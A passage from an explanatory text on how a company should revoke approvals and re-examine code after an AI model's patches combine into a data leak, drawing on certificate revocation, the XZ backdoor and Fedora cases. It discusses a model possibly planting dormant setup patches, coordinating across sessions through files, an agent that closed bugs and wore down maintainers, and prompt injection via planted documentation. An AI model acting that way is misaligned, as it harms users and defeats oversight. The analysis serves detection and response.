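To sign programs, a publisher buys a *signing certificate* from a *certificate authority*, a firm that first checks who the publisher is. The certificate links the publisher's name to a cryptographic key. The publisher computes a hash of each program and signs it with the secret half of the key. When a user opens the program, the operating system can check the signature and show the publisher's name, or a warning if the check fails.

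A signing certificate is very different from C1 to C8. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), which sets out the industry's rules, describes such certificates as "identifying only the publisher of software". The authority that issues a certificate makes no claim about how a program behaves and usually never sees the program. One certificate can cover hundreds of programs, while C4 covers a single patch. The nearest equivalent in the example is the company's decision to accept work from a particular model.

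### How malware outlives a revocation

Signing certificates expire, and a publisher can't easily replace the signatures on copies that customers have already installed. Publishers therefore use a *trusted timestamp*, a statement from a separate service that a signature existed at a certain time. If the certificate was valid at that time, the signature stays valid after the certificate expires, even on malware, because malware authors can get timestamps too.

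When an authority revokes a certificate, it sets a *revocation date*, which can be earlier than the day it publishes the revocation. Let *r* be the revocation date and *t* the time on a program's timestamp. The program stays valid if

*t* < *r*,

and fails the check otherwise. A signed program with no timestamp fails whatever the date.

In an invented case, a thief copies an honest publisher's key. Every program in the timeline has a trusted timestamp.

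| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The authority issues the certificate |
| 10 April | The publisher signs an accounting program |
| 20 May | The thief copies the key |
| 1 June | The thief signs malware A |
| 15 June | The publisher signs an update to the accounting program |
| 3 August | The thief signs malware B |
| 10 August | An antivirus company finds B and reports it |
| 11 August | The authority publishes the revocation |

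The authority now has to choose the revocation date, and each choice leaves different programs valid.

| Revocation date | Malware A | Malware B | Accounting program | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August, when it publishes the revocation | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 3 August, when the thief signed B | Valid | Fails | Valid | Valid |
| 20 May, when the thief copied the key | Fails | Fails | Valid | Fails |
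| 2 March, when it issued the certificate | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the authority dates the revocation to the day it is published, future signatures will be invalid, but both pieces of malware will stay valid. The authority can avoid this by *backdating* the revocation. But it knows only about B, so it will probably choose 3 August, and A will keep running without a warning. The best date is 20 May, but possibly only the thief knows it. Even that date invalidates the honest update, which the publisher then has to sign again with a new certificate and send to its customers.

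### Cancelling every signature

*Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) describes a worse case, in which an attacker poses as a real company, obtains a certificate in its name, and signs and timestamps a large stock of malware before releasing any of it. A revocation dated to the discovery of the first sample would leave the whole stock valid, because all the timestamps are earlier than that date.

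One proposal is a *hard revocation*, in which the authority sets the revocation date to the day it issued the certificate. No valid timestamp can be earlier than that, so every signature fails. A *soft revocation* uses a later date, and anything the publisher signed before that date remains valid. Hard revocation needs no change to existing systems, because they already have a field for the revocation date.

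How much legitimate software a hard revocation affects depends on how the attacker got the certificate. If the attacker obtained it by fraud, no legitimate software is affected. If the attacker stole an honest publisher's key, a hard revocation also invalidates the signatures on everything the publisher signed with it, possibly including programs that thousands of customers use. Kotzias and colleagues leave it to the certificate authority to distinguish the two cases. They also point out that an attacker could claim its key was stolen, hoping for a soft revocation that leaves the signatures on its earlier malware valid.

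Fraud now seems to be more common than theft. According to Expel's *Code-signing certificate abuse in the Black Basta chat leaks*, the usual method is to impersonate a company and get a certificate directly from the certificate authority. Theft is rare because publishers' keys are tied to physical hardware. In one of Expel's examples, the signature on a fake copy of Photoshop names a company that sells pizza, bread and pasta mix. If most abuse works this way, hard revocation should be the normal response to signed malware, and a publisher who wants a later revocation date should have to show that someone stole its key.

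Another, smaller drawback of hard revocation is that if the revocation date is also the issue date, the entry no longer shows when the authority discovered the abuse. Kotzias and colleagues note that authorities might welcome this, since it hides how long they took.

### How often authorities got the date wrong

Kotzias and colleagues examined about 357,000 suspicious files from 2006 to February 2015, about 142,500 of them signed. Authorities had revoked only 17% of the certificates behind the signed malware and 15% of those behind unwanted programs such as adware. Even the most active authority had revoked only 43% of the certificates it had issued to such publishers. Just over half of the revocations gave a reason, which was often a stolen key even when the certificate's owner appeared to be abusing it. This matters for dating a revocation because a stolen key is the main argument for a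 soft revocation.

*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when authorities do revoke a certificate. The researchers collected 145,582 signing certificates, mostly from the security company Symantec, and downloaded the authorities' revocation lists every day from April to September 2017. They needed daily copies because a list gives the revocation date but not the day the entry first appeared.

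During those months, the authorities added 2,617 certificates to the lists, and the team could match 254 of them to known malware. On average, the authorities published the revocation 171.4 days after the malware first came to light. The median was 38 days, so a few very slow cases raised the average considerably, and the slowest took more than four years. The delay is measured from when antivirus companies could have known about the malware, which may be well before anyone told the authority. The figures also leave out certificates that nobody had revoked by the end of the study, so the true delays were probably longer.

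Only 17% of the 5,410 revoked certificates in the collection had a hard revocation. In 132 cases, the revocation date was after the certificate's expiry date, so the revocation had no effect on any properly timestamped program.

To look for malware that had escaped in this way, the team used a separate set of 1,022 revoked certificates with known signing dates. Authorities had given 891 of them a soft revocation, but for 45 of those (5%), the revocation date was later than the signing date of the oldest known malware. As a result, 250 malicious files still had valid signatures. The paper's summary gives higher totals of 62 certificates and 402 files. The revocation dates were wrong by 1 to 1,019 days.

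These counts include only malware that someone had found. To estimate how much remained hidden, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If Symantec had seen *n*₁ certificates that signed malware, VirusTotal (a public malware-scanning service) had seen *n*₂, and *p* were in both sets, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *p*.

For example, if one set has 100, the other has 80 and 20 are in both, the estimate is 400, although the two sets together contain only 160. In the real data, the estimated total averaged 2.74 times the number observed. Security companies share samples, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. An authority that dates a revocation to the oldest malware it knows about is therefore likely to choose too late a date.

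### Getting the revocation to every machine

A computer can learn of a revocation by downloading the authority's list of revoked certificates or by asking the authority's server about one certificate. Kim and colleagues found faults in both methods. In their collection, 788 certificates didn't give an address for a list or a server, so no computer could check whether they had been revoked. Thirteen lists were unreachable throughout the study, and 15 servers also had problems. A reseller had let one address lapse, so anyone could have bought it and published a false list there.

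Windows made these faults more serious because it treated a program as safe when a revocation check gave no clear answer. The industry's rules at the time required it to treat the program as unsigned. For 19 certificates, the list showed a revocation while the server reported that the certificate was good. Windows checked the server first and then didn't check the list, so malware signed with those certificates ran as trusted software.

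Another 278 revoked certificates appeared on the revocation lists and later disappeared. One authority explained that its system had been deleting entries once the certificates expired, which is a mistake when timestamped programs stay valid after the certificate expires.

The company can avoid most of this by keeping a single list and having its deployment tool block every installation when it can't reach the list. Services that are already running need only raise an alarm, because if they stopped whenever the list was unreachable, a fault in the list's server could shut down the whole company. The entry for P4 should stay on the list as long as any backup or installer contains P4's code, even if the company replaced the patch years ago.

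### The rules since 2024

The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and software suppliers, has tightened its requirements since these studies. The June 2026 version includes the following.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Deadline | The authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of having reasonable assurance that someone used it to sign suspect code |
| Revocation date | The authority must investigate and set a past date where appropriate; for a stolen key, this should be the earliest date of suspected theft |
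| Correction | The authority may change the date if it later learns of a better one |
| Time on the list | An entry must stay for at least ten years after the certificate expires |
| Lifetime | A certificate issued since 1 March 2026 may last at most 460 days |

The 24-hour deadline for suspect code took effect in April 2024. At the time of Kim and colleagues' study, authorities had seven days. The typical delay may well be shorter now, but the new deadline doesn't limit how long malware can go unnoticed, and it starts only once the authority is reasonably sure. The authority must begin investigating a report within 24 hours but has no deadline for reaching a conclusion. It may also delay a revocation at a software supplier's request if revoking immediately could do widespread damage.

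The previous maximum certificate lifetime was 39 months, according to DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* (2025). The 459-day limit makes hard revocation less harmful to an honest publisher, who now loses at most about 15 months of signed software instead of more than three years' worth. It doesn't affect malware that already has a timestamp, because the signature remains valid after the certificate expires.

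### DigiCert in April 2026

DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, had to make these decisions in the spring of 2026. On 2 April, an attacker posing as a customer sent its support staff a file that looked like a screenshot. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026), drawing on DigiCert's incident report, explains that the file was a Windows screensaver, a kind of program. It infected a support analyst's computer. DigiCert found the infection the next day and believed it had contained the attack.

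DigiCert didn't discover until 14 April that a second analyst's computer was infected. It later clarified that the security sensor was either missing or only partly configured on the affected systems, according to a correction in Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*. The attacker could see, through the support portal, the codes that customers use to collect ordered certificates. A code and an approved order were enough to obtain the certificate, and the attacker used some of the certificates to sign data-stealing malware.

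DigiCert revoked 60 certificates between 14 and 17 April. VPN Central's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates used to sign Zhong Stealer malware* gives the breakdown:

| Certificates | Reason for revocation |
|---|---|
| 11 | Outside researchers had reported them, and DigiCert tied them to the attacker |
| 16 | DigiCert's own investigation tied them to the attacker |
| 33 | DigiCert could not confirm that the customer controlled them |

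More than half of the revocations were therefore precautions. Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident* reports that DigiCert made all 60 hard revocations, with each date set back to the day of issue. That was clearly right for the 27 certificates tied to the attacker. It was also reasonable for the other 33, because the codes were for certificates that customers had not yet collected, so any honest customer had probably had little time to sign anything.

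DigiCert's account of its speed is less convincing. It says it revoked each certificate within 24 hours of discovering the problem with it. But in VPN Central's timeline, the first outside report arrived on 5 April and DigiCert expanded its investigation only on 14 April. A deadline that starts at "discovery" gives a firm little reason to follow up early reports quickly. The company in the example should start its deadline when the first report of a leak arrives, and restrict the suspect code while it investigates.

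At about the same time, Microsoft's Defender antivirus wrongly identified some of DigiCert's root certificates as malicious and removed them from users' computers. A root certificate supports all the certificates that an authority issues under it, so removing one can make a lot of legitimate software look untrustworthy. DigiCert (2026) stated that this was unrelated to the misissued certificates and that Microsoft's update should restore the roots automatically. The AI company should be able to reverse a mistaken group revocation just as quickly.

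### Choosing a date for dormant code

Suppose the company accepted P2 on 3 March 2026, two weeks before P4, and P8 started the leak on 17 November. If the company dated the revocation to 17 November because the system was safe until then, it would withdraw only the approval of P8. The approvals of P2, P4 and P5 would stand because they are older, just as malware A stayed valid in the earlier timeline.

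The right revocation date is that of the first setup patch, P2, but the company doesn't know this on the day of the leak because it hasn't yet traced the contributing set. It can't wait for the trace to set a date, because other sessions may keep building on the setup patches. It therefore needs a provisional date, which it can correct later as the industry's rules allow.

The provisional date should be early, because if it is too late, setup patches keep their approval and nobody has a reason to look at them. A date that is too early makes reviewers spend time on harmless patches and delays some new work. It won't shut down the company's products, since suspending an approval doesn't stop the code from running.

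Suppose also that the model had begun work on 9 February and submitted 60 other patches before P1. The company's list might then develop like this:

| Entry made | Revocation applies from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | 9 February, the model's first session | The leak has begun, and nobody knows which patches it needed |
| 24 November | 3 March, the start of session S1 | Tracing has shown that P2 is the earliest setup patch |
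| 10 December | 20 February, the start of an older session | Further tests have found a second contributing set with an older patch in it |

The second entry restores the approvals of the 60 earlier patches, unless the company has another reason to doubt them. The third suspends some of them again. It may never be needed, but the company should allow for it because tracing may later find an earlier setup patch, just as an authority may later learn of older malware. Keeping all three entries also avoids the drawback of hard revocation that Kotzias and colleagues noted, since anyone can see both the date that applies and the day the company chose it.

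The revocation should date from the start of the session, because a cut-off at the moment the company accepted P2 would miss P1, which came from the same session shortly before. The company has to compare this cut-off with dates the model couldn't change. Git takes a commit's date from the machine that made the commit, so a session could make a patch look older than it is. The time of acceptance in the company's append-only log is safer. Software publishers get their timestamps from a separate service for the same reason.

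A certificate authority can only choose a cutoff date, and everything the publisher signed after that date becomes invalid. The company can be more selective. P3, P6 and P7 came after 3 March, but once tracing shows they had no part in the leak, reviewers can restore their approvals one at a time. P6 also has to wait for a replacement for P4. Proofs that never relied on the model's claims or on the failed assumption don't need a cutoff date.

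The revocation date may also depend on the cause of the leak. If the sessions went wrong because of a system prompt that the company introduced on 1 March, the case resembles a stolen key. The prompt gives no new reason to doubt earlier work, so a soft revocation is enough. If the fault lies in the model's weights, the case resembles a certificate obtained by fraud, because the same weights produced every patch from that version. The revocation should then go back to the version's first session, even if the earliest setup patch came months later.

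## Deciding how much other code to re-examine

The company has traced the leak to P2, P4, P5 and P8 and now has to decide how much of the model's other work to check again. Code that has caused no trouble so far may contain another dormant combination. But rereading hundreds of old patches takes weeks, and removing them takes away features that people use.

### Four scopes of suspicion

Suppose the model has written 404 patches for the company since February. Of these, 400 are outside the contributing set: P1, P3, P6 and P7, the 60 patches that came before P1, and 336 in the company's other codebases. Suppose also that the provider released a new version of the model in September. The February version wrote 250 of the 400 and all of P1 to P7, while the September version wrote the other 150 and P8.

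| Scope | Other patches to check | What it misses | What it wrongly suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contributing set | None | Every dormant combination that nobody has activated yet | No other work |
| The same sessions (S1, S2, S3, S5) | 2 | Anything from S4 or from sessions in other codebases | P1 and P3 |
| The version that wrote the setup patches | 250 | Anything from the September version | P1, P3, P6, P7 and probably most of the other 246 |
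| The whole model | 400 | Code from other producers, and model code that a developer pasted in under her own name | The same patches, and probably most of the September version's 150 |

The tests support the narrowest scope for only one kind of harm. They identified the patches the leak needed, but did not check whether another patch could help to delete a backup next year. Widening the scope to other patches from the same sessions adds little here because each session produced only one or two. It would add much more if S3 had run for two days and produced thirty.

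How much other code to re-examine, like the revocation date, depends on why the sessions went wrong. If a web page misled S3, it may have misled sessions of other models too. If the cause lies in the weights, the September version may share it, because providers often build a new version from an old one or train both on much of the same data.

The company will usually have to decide how much other code to re-examine before it knows the cause. DigiCert also acted before it knew the cause when it revoked 33 certificates as a precaution. Maintainers of open-source software have faced the same choice about human contributors, and about one account that an AI agent seems to have operated.

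### XZ Utils: one contributor, fifteen months of commits

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. In 2024, a co-maintainer who used the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into two of its releases. Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, reviewed Jia Tan's work commit by commit, and the review is on Tukaani, the project's website. *xz backdoor*, which Collin wrote as Larhzu (2024), gives the dates of the clean-up.

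| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The earliest commits in Collin's review |
| January 2024 | Jia Tan makes the first commit that prepares for the backdoor |
| February 2024 | He adds the backdoor files, which look like test data, and releases version 5.6.0 with a trigger in a build script |
| 26 February 2024 | He disables a security check with one stray character |
| March 2024 | He updates the backdoor files and releases version 5.6.1 |
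| 29 March 2024 | The backdoor becomes public |
| 30 March 2024 | Collin repairs the security check |
| 29 May 2024 | Collin publishes the finished review and clean releases |

This is an unusual case of deferred activation because the trigger was never in the Git repository. The backdoor files there were harmless without it. Jia Tan put the trigger only in the *tarballs*, the archives that he built, signed and released for download. A review limited to accepted patches would therefore have found the backdoor files but not the trigger. Collin also compared the older tarballs that Jia Tan had signed, 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, with the repository and found nothing malicious. The company should likewise check any installers or server images that the model's sessions built.

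Collin judged most of the commits to be sound, though many had needed small repairs. One from January 2023, for example, introduced an ordinary bug that he and Jia Tan fixed that November. Some commits that outsiders found suspicious had innocent explanations. Collin himself had requested a large and complicated change to the decoder, and Jia Tan had put one commit in Collin's name because the two had agreed to it.

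A stray full stop in a build file made a test for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do, fail every time, so programs built with that file ran without this protection. Velvindron (2024) traced the full stop to Jia Tan with git blame, which worked because the sabotage added text instead of deleting it. This sabotage was separate from the backdoor, so a search limited to the backdoor's contributing set would have missed it.

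Collin removed the backdoor files and repaired the Landlock test. He kept one commit that had been part of the preparation, because it does nothing by itself and could be useful later. He also removed ifunc, a feature Jia Tan had helped develop, so he no longer had to worry about the commits behind it. If few people would miss a feature, removing it can be less work than reviewing it. He left the eight commits with malicious files in the repository's history; erasing them would have changed the identifiers of all later commits.

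Suspicion also spread to other projects. On Openwall's security mailing list, one researcher pointed out that Jia Tan had removed a filter on error messages in libarchive, another compression project, and that its maintainers had reverted the change. Another participant thought a series of Linux kernel patches that Jia Tan had helped write was probably safe but deserved more scrutiny.

Debian, a major Linux distribution, had to decide what to ship when Collin's review had hardly begun. It replaced 5.6.1 with the older 5.4.5 in its development versions. Joey Hess, a former Debian developer, objected on the project's bug tracker. He counted at least 750 commits or contributions by Jia Tan and said that 5.4.5 still contained most of them. He proposed going back to 5.3.1 and reapplying the later security fixes. Others replied that several packages, including Debian's own package manager, used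 functions that 5.3.1 didn't have. Debian kept 5.4.5 for the time being. Collin's review later supported that choice, but Hess was right that nobody could know this in March.

### Minnesota: reverting first and reviewing later

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately faulty patches, which they called "hypocrite commits", to the Linux kernel to test whether reviewers would notice. The kernel's developers came to believe in April 2021 that the group had started again, according to Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021), writing for the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. On 20 April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches.

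The next day, Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *[PATCH 000/190] Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, proposed to revert 190 commits from the university's email addresses. Another 68 needed manual review because Git couldn't revert them automatically or someone had already fixed or reverted them. He saw the earlier fixes and reverts as evidence that the submissions were "almost universally wrong" and promised to restore any that turned out to be valid.

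By that evening, other developers had objected to 24 of the 190 proposed reverts, according to a count in a message that Kroah-Hartman (2021) answered. Doug Ledford complained that the 190 commits were collateral damage and that the faulty patches had come from addresses the search didn't cover. Ts'o (2021) replied that the reverts would go through normal review before they took effect.

The board then reviewed 435 commits. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the result.

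| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of repair | 39 |
| Already repaired by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

About 80% of the commits were correct, so Kroah-Hartman's first impression was badly wrong. About 15% had been faulty at some point, but that doesn't establish bad faith, because honest kernel developers make mistakes too. The board's search also missed an account that a visiting student had used to send four patches, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

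Reverting all 190 commits would also have done damage. Many had added missing error checks, so the revert would have deleted 826 lines and added only 306. A week later, Kroah-Hartman proposed seven more reverts, one of which would have replaced code that returned an error with an older line that can crash the kernel. If the company removes everything the model wrote, it will also remove any checks the model added, and may create the same kind of gap as P5.

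Kroah-Hartman explained a better rule, adopted during the review, in *[PATCH 0/7] Second set of revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* (2021). He dropped the revert if the original commit was valid; if it was faulty, he kept the revert and added a correct fix so that the original problem didn't return. Mott reports in *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University* that 37 reverts went into the kernel in May, and that Kroah-Hartman thanked more than 80 developers for their help.

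Readers of the news site LWN argued about the order of these steps in the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One thought a project should immediately revert everything suspicious until someone clears it, and another answered that nobody can blindly revert 400 patches. For the company, it seems best to compromise by suspending the approvals at once, isolating whatever handles customer records, and removing code only after someone has read it.

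### Fedora: tracing an agent through an account

On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to a contributor whose account seemed to be running an AI agent. His messages on Fedora's development list describe how he went through the account's history in Bugzilla, the project's bug tracker, and followed links from there to code it had proposed to other projects.

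He found that the account had assigned itself dozens of bugs that it had no power to fix, closed bugs before a repair reached Fedora, and dismissed others with comments that a language model had apparently written. It had also submitted incorrect repairs and answered objections at such length that one maintainer gave in and merged the code.

About an hour and a half after his first message, Williamson reported that the contributor had replied, that the contributor's credentials had been stolen, and that someone else was behind the agent. Williamson then widened his search from the actions that looked wrong to everything the account had done, and asked others to help. The account's odd behaviour went back to at least 7 April. A second account had opened some of the proposals to other projects, so checking only the first account would have missed them.

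The merged code shipped in version 45.5 of Anaconda, the Fedora installer, on 26 May, and the maintainers reverted it in version 45.6 on 2 June. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* adds that several other projects had also accepted some of the agent's changes, and that Fedora revoked the account's group privileges. Nobody has shown that the agent was preparing an attack, and its mistakes look at least as much like careless automation as like preparation for one.

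The company should also review what the model's sessions did besides writing code, such as closing tickets or approving other people's patches. Much of the clean-up did not involve patches, and a wrongly closed bug report can hide a real fault for months.

### What changes when the contributor is a model

Collin could judge many of Jia Tan's commits because he remembered asking for them or discussing them. For a model's patches, the company has only the stored records. The contributor's history is also less informative when the contributor is a model, because a fault in its weights has no turning point, whereas a person may change course after a year of building trust or lose control of an account on a particular day.

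Thousands of sessions can run on the same weights without sharing any memory. One bad session is therefore some evidence about all the others, but how much depends on whether the weights or that session's instructions caused the problem. That is a separate question from whether the model is at fault, though people rarely have to distinguish the two when the contributor is human.

Scale is probably the greatest practical difference. The Minnesota review took more than 80 developers for 435 commits, or about five commits each. If a model had written 6,000 of a company's 10,000 patches, reviewing them with the same workload per person would require about 1,100 developers. Going back to an earlier version wouldn't help much. Debian had trouble doing so because a few packages needed newer functions from one library, whereas here most of the human-written code would depend on the model's code.

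The company can have a different AI model read the code first, which makes a large review practical. That model may overlook some of the same flaws as the suspect one, so people should read the riskiest patches themselves. The company should also recheck patches by other authors if the suspect model was their only reviewer.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

For each group of patches, the company can leave the code alone, review it or remove it. Five quantities determine the cheapest option:

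- *q* is the chance that a patch has a part in some undiscovered dormant harm.
- *H* is the expected loss from such a patch if it stays, which is the chance that something activates it times the damage it would do.
- *d* is the chance that a reviewer recognises such a patch.
- *c* is the cost of reviewing one patch.
- *f* is the cost of losing what one patch does.

The expected costs per patch are then

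leave: *qH*  
review: *c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*H*  
remove: *f*

Review includes some remaining harm because reviewers miss things. It is cheaper than leaving the code alone when

*qdH* > *c*,

which means that the harm a review can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs.

Suppose a review takes two hours and costs $200, and losing an average patch costs $6,000. A dormant patch has a 10% chance of activation and would then cause $2 million of damage, so *H* is $200,000. Reviewers recognise half of such patches, which may be generous, since they accepted P2, P4 and P5 the first time. With these invented figures, review is worthwhile if more than 0.2% of the patches (one in 500) are bad.

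The company would expect more bad patches in sessions that contributed to the leak than in unrelated ones. With a guess for each group, the totals are:

| Group | Patches | Assumed *q* | Leave | Review | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sessions | 2 | 5% | $20,000 | $10,400 | $12,000 |
| Rest of the February version | 248 | 0.5% | $248,000 | $173,600 | $1,488,000 |
| September version | 150 | 0.1% | $30,000 | $45,000 | $900,000 |

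On these figures, the company should review the February version's 250 patches for $50,000 and leave the other 150 alone. Removing a whole group is never the cheapest option, but removing a single patch can be. If removing P1 would cost the company less than $5,200, the company should remove it without a review, much as Collin did with ifunc.

The formula treats each bad patch as a separate harm. If three patches set up one leak, it counts the damage three times, although reviewers also have three chances to notice the leak. The larger weakness is that *q* is a guess. If the September version's rate were 0.3% instead of 0.1%, reviewing its patches would be worthwhile too.

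### What a clean sample of 60 shows

The company could test its guesses by reviewing 60 of the 400 patches, chosen at random, for $12,000. If any of the 60 turns out to be bad, it should review the rest. If the sample is clean, the conclusion depends on how many bad patches there might be. With *k* bad patches among the 400 and reviewers who never miss one, the chance of a clean sample is the number of ways to choose 60 good patches divided by the number of ways to choose any 60:

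C(400 − *k*, 60) / C(400, 60).

The table gives this chance, and the chance when reviewers recognise only half of the bad patches they read.

| Bad patches among the 400 | Clean sample, perfect reviewers | Clean sample, reviewers who miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 93% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% |
| 10 | 19% | 46% |
| 20 | 4% | 21% |

With perfect reviewers, a clean sample is good evidence that fewer than about 20 patches are bad. If reviewers miss half of the bad patches, that limit roughly doubles. Neither result comes close to showing that no patch is bad. If only one patch were bad, the company would have to review 380 of the 400 to have a 95% chance of including it.

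Sampling works much better for common faults than for rare ones. In the Minnesota case, a random sample of 60 of the 435 commits would have included about nine that had been faulty at some point. Reviewing the sample would have shown within a day or two that most of the work was sound. In the XZ case, if Hess's count of 750 commits is right, a random sample of 60 would have missed all eight commits with malicious files about half the time.

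The company should therefore estimate how likely bad patches are before it draws any conclusion from a clean sample. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that the model was careless throughout and left 20 bad patches, and otherwise expects none. That averages two bad patches in 400, or 0.5%, which is enough to justify a full review. If reviewers who miss half the bad patches they read find none in the sample, the chance of widespread carelessness falls from 10% to about 2%, and the expected rate of bad patches among the 340 unread falls to about 0.12%. Reviewing another patch would then cost $200 and prevent about $120 of harm, so the company can stop.

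Suppose instead that the company sees a 50% chance that the model planted exactly four bad patches. The average is again two in 400, but a clean sample lowers the chance only from 50% to about 42%, because the sample would probably have looked clean even if the four bad patches existed. The expected rate among the unread patches is still about 0.46%, and reviewing each one would prevent about $460 of harm. The company should therefore review all 340.

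The company can at least review the riskiest patches first. Suppose that 80 of the 340 patches delete checks, change permissions or read their instructions from a settings file, as the setup patches for the leak did, and that half of the remaining risk lies in those 80. Reviewing each of them would then prevent about $970 of harm, against about $300 for each of the other 260. The company should start with the 80, but the model could have avoided such obvious places and put its patches among the 260. Those are still worth reviewing, since each review costs $200, less than the harm it would prevent.

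## What the traced patches show about the model

The number of old patches the company should review depends partly on whether the model was careless or planned the leak. The traced patches are the first evidence of which it was. P2, P4 and P5 could be steps in a plan, or three ordinary pieces of work that happened to combine.

### The case for a plan

The leak required a flexible scheduler, a configurable export destination and no check on addresses. The model's patches created all three conditions, although it could have made hundreds of other changes to the codebase. A model preparing a leak would have had to make patches much like these, but a model working honestly would rarely create all three conditions.

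The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this argument. It is how much more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. The company multiplies it by the odds it gave the explanation beforehand:

odds of a plan after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the company had put the chance of such a plan at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. It now judges that a leak like this had a 40% chance of happening if the model had such a plan and a 2% chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

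The company could instead judge the patches one at a time. If each of the three is four times as probable with a plan as without one, and the evidence from each is independent, the joint ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the evidence overlaps, the joint ratio is smaller, perhaps 8.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a plan, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak as a whole | 20 | 17% | 69% |
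| Three independent patches | 64 | 39% | 88% |
| Three overlapping patches | 8 | 8% | 47% |

A company that saw a 39% chance that its main code producer was working against it would be reckless to carry on as before. But the 39% depends heavily on the starting figure, which is hard to estimate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so a plan is not a far-fetched explanation. To turn those incidents into a rate, the company would also need to know how many sessions went as they should.

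### What hindsight does to innocent patches

Ordinary patches can look like preparation once somebody knows how a leak happened. The model's 400 other patches probably include several that make a value configurable, relax a limit or delete code that seems unused. If 1% of the 400 would look like preparation for some possible leak, the company should expect four such patches even if the model planned nothing.

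The tracing also picked out P2, P4 and P5 because the leak depended on them, and it would have done the same if the leak had been an accident. The way they fit together therefore can't count as evidence of a plan. The number of patches can't either, because the certificates are meant to stop any single patch that breaks the policy, so the accidents that get past them will mostly involve combinations of patches.

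The ratio of 20 can still hold despite this objection, but only if the 2% covers every leak that would have led to the same investigation. If the company estimates only the chance of an accident through exactly this scheduler and this export routine, the result will be tiny, and a plan will seem almost certain. But a model with a plan could have chosen many other routes, so this exact combination is unlikely under both explanations.

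The ratio of 4 for each patch has to come from evidence other than the patch's part in the leak. The company could see whether S3 described the check accurately in its commit message, because the search for the contributing set never used the messages. It could also mix the three setup patches with 27 others from the same months and ask reviewers who haven't heard about the leak which ones they would question. If they pick out P5, hindsight alone doesn't explain why it looks odd.

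Evidence can also favour the model. The record for P4 shows that a person asked for configurable destinations and that S2 never opened the scheduler. If a session with a plan would leave such a record 30% of the time, and an honest one 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is one third. This lowers the probability of a plan from 17% to about 6%.

### Three patches that may count as one

The company can multiply the three ratios only if, under each explanation, finding one oddity doesn't change the chance of finding the next. Suppose none of the three setup patches came with a test that used an outside address. The company might expect this omission in 80% of patches that belong to a plan and 20% of honest ones, which gives the ratio of 4. If the omissions are independent, the chance of all three is 51.2% under a plan and 0.8% without one, and the ratio is 64.

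But all the certificates assumed that the settings file listed only internal addresses, and honest sessions that shared this assumption had little reason to test any others. If the assumption raises the chance that honest sessions would make all three omissions from 0.8% to 6.4%, the joint ratio falls to 8, and the chance of a plan falls from 39% to about 8%. The effect would be similar if the three tickets came from one product plan, because a decision to let regional offices run their own exports could lead honest sessions to produce both P2 and P4.

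Sessions of the same version also share their weights, so a habit of deleting code that never seems to run would show up in all of them even if they had no shared plan. Similar behaviour in S1, S2 and S3 is therefore weak evidence that they were working towards the same leak.

The sessions shared no memory, so a plan would have had to pass between them some other way. S1 could have left a note in a file that S3 later read, and the file hashes in their records would show this. S3 could also see what P2 and P4 had changed, so a model inclined to cause leaks might have continued from the code without any message. If the model has that inclination, though, the other 400 patches should contain more half-finished combinations.

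### Instructions from somebody else

An honest model may also have written harmful code because an outsider told it to. In a *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions in a web page, document or message, and a model that reads them treats them as part of its task. For example, S3 might have read an outside library's documentation, where someone had planted an instruction for coding agents to delete checks on destinations. P5 would then be part of the outsider's plan rather than the model's.

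Leaving out this possibility makes the model look guiltier than it should. Suppose there is a 3% chance that somebody planted such instructions, and that a leak would then be as likely as if the model had planned it. The chance of a leak without a plan by the model becomes

0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 40% ≈ 3.1%.

The likelihood ratio drops from 20 to about 13, and the chance that the model planned the leak from 17% to about 11%.

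Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe other rival causes in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. In their hypothetical case, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Besides a prompt injection, they list as possible causes poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, an update to the model, and weak controls on what the assistant may do.

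If the company kept S3's transcript and copies of the pages the model read, it can search them for planted text. Finding some would not show that the text caused the model to delete the check, since the model may have ignored it. The company would still have to rerun the session without the text to see whether the model deletes the check anyway.

### Misalignment and mistake

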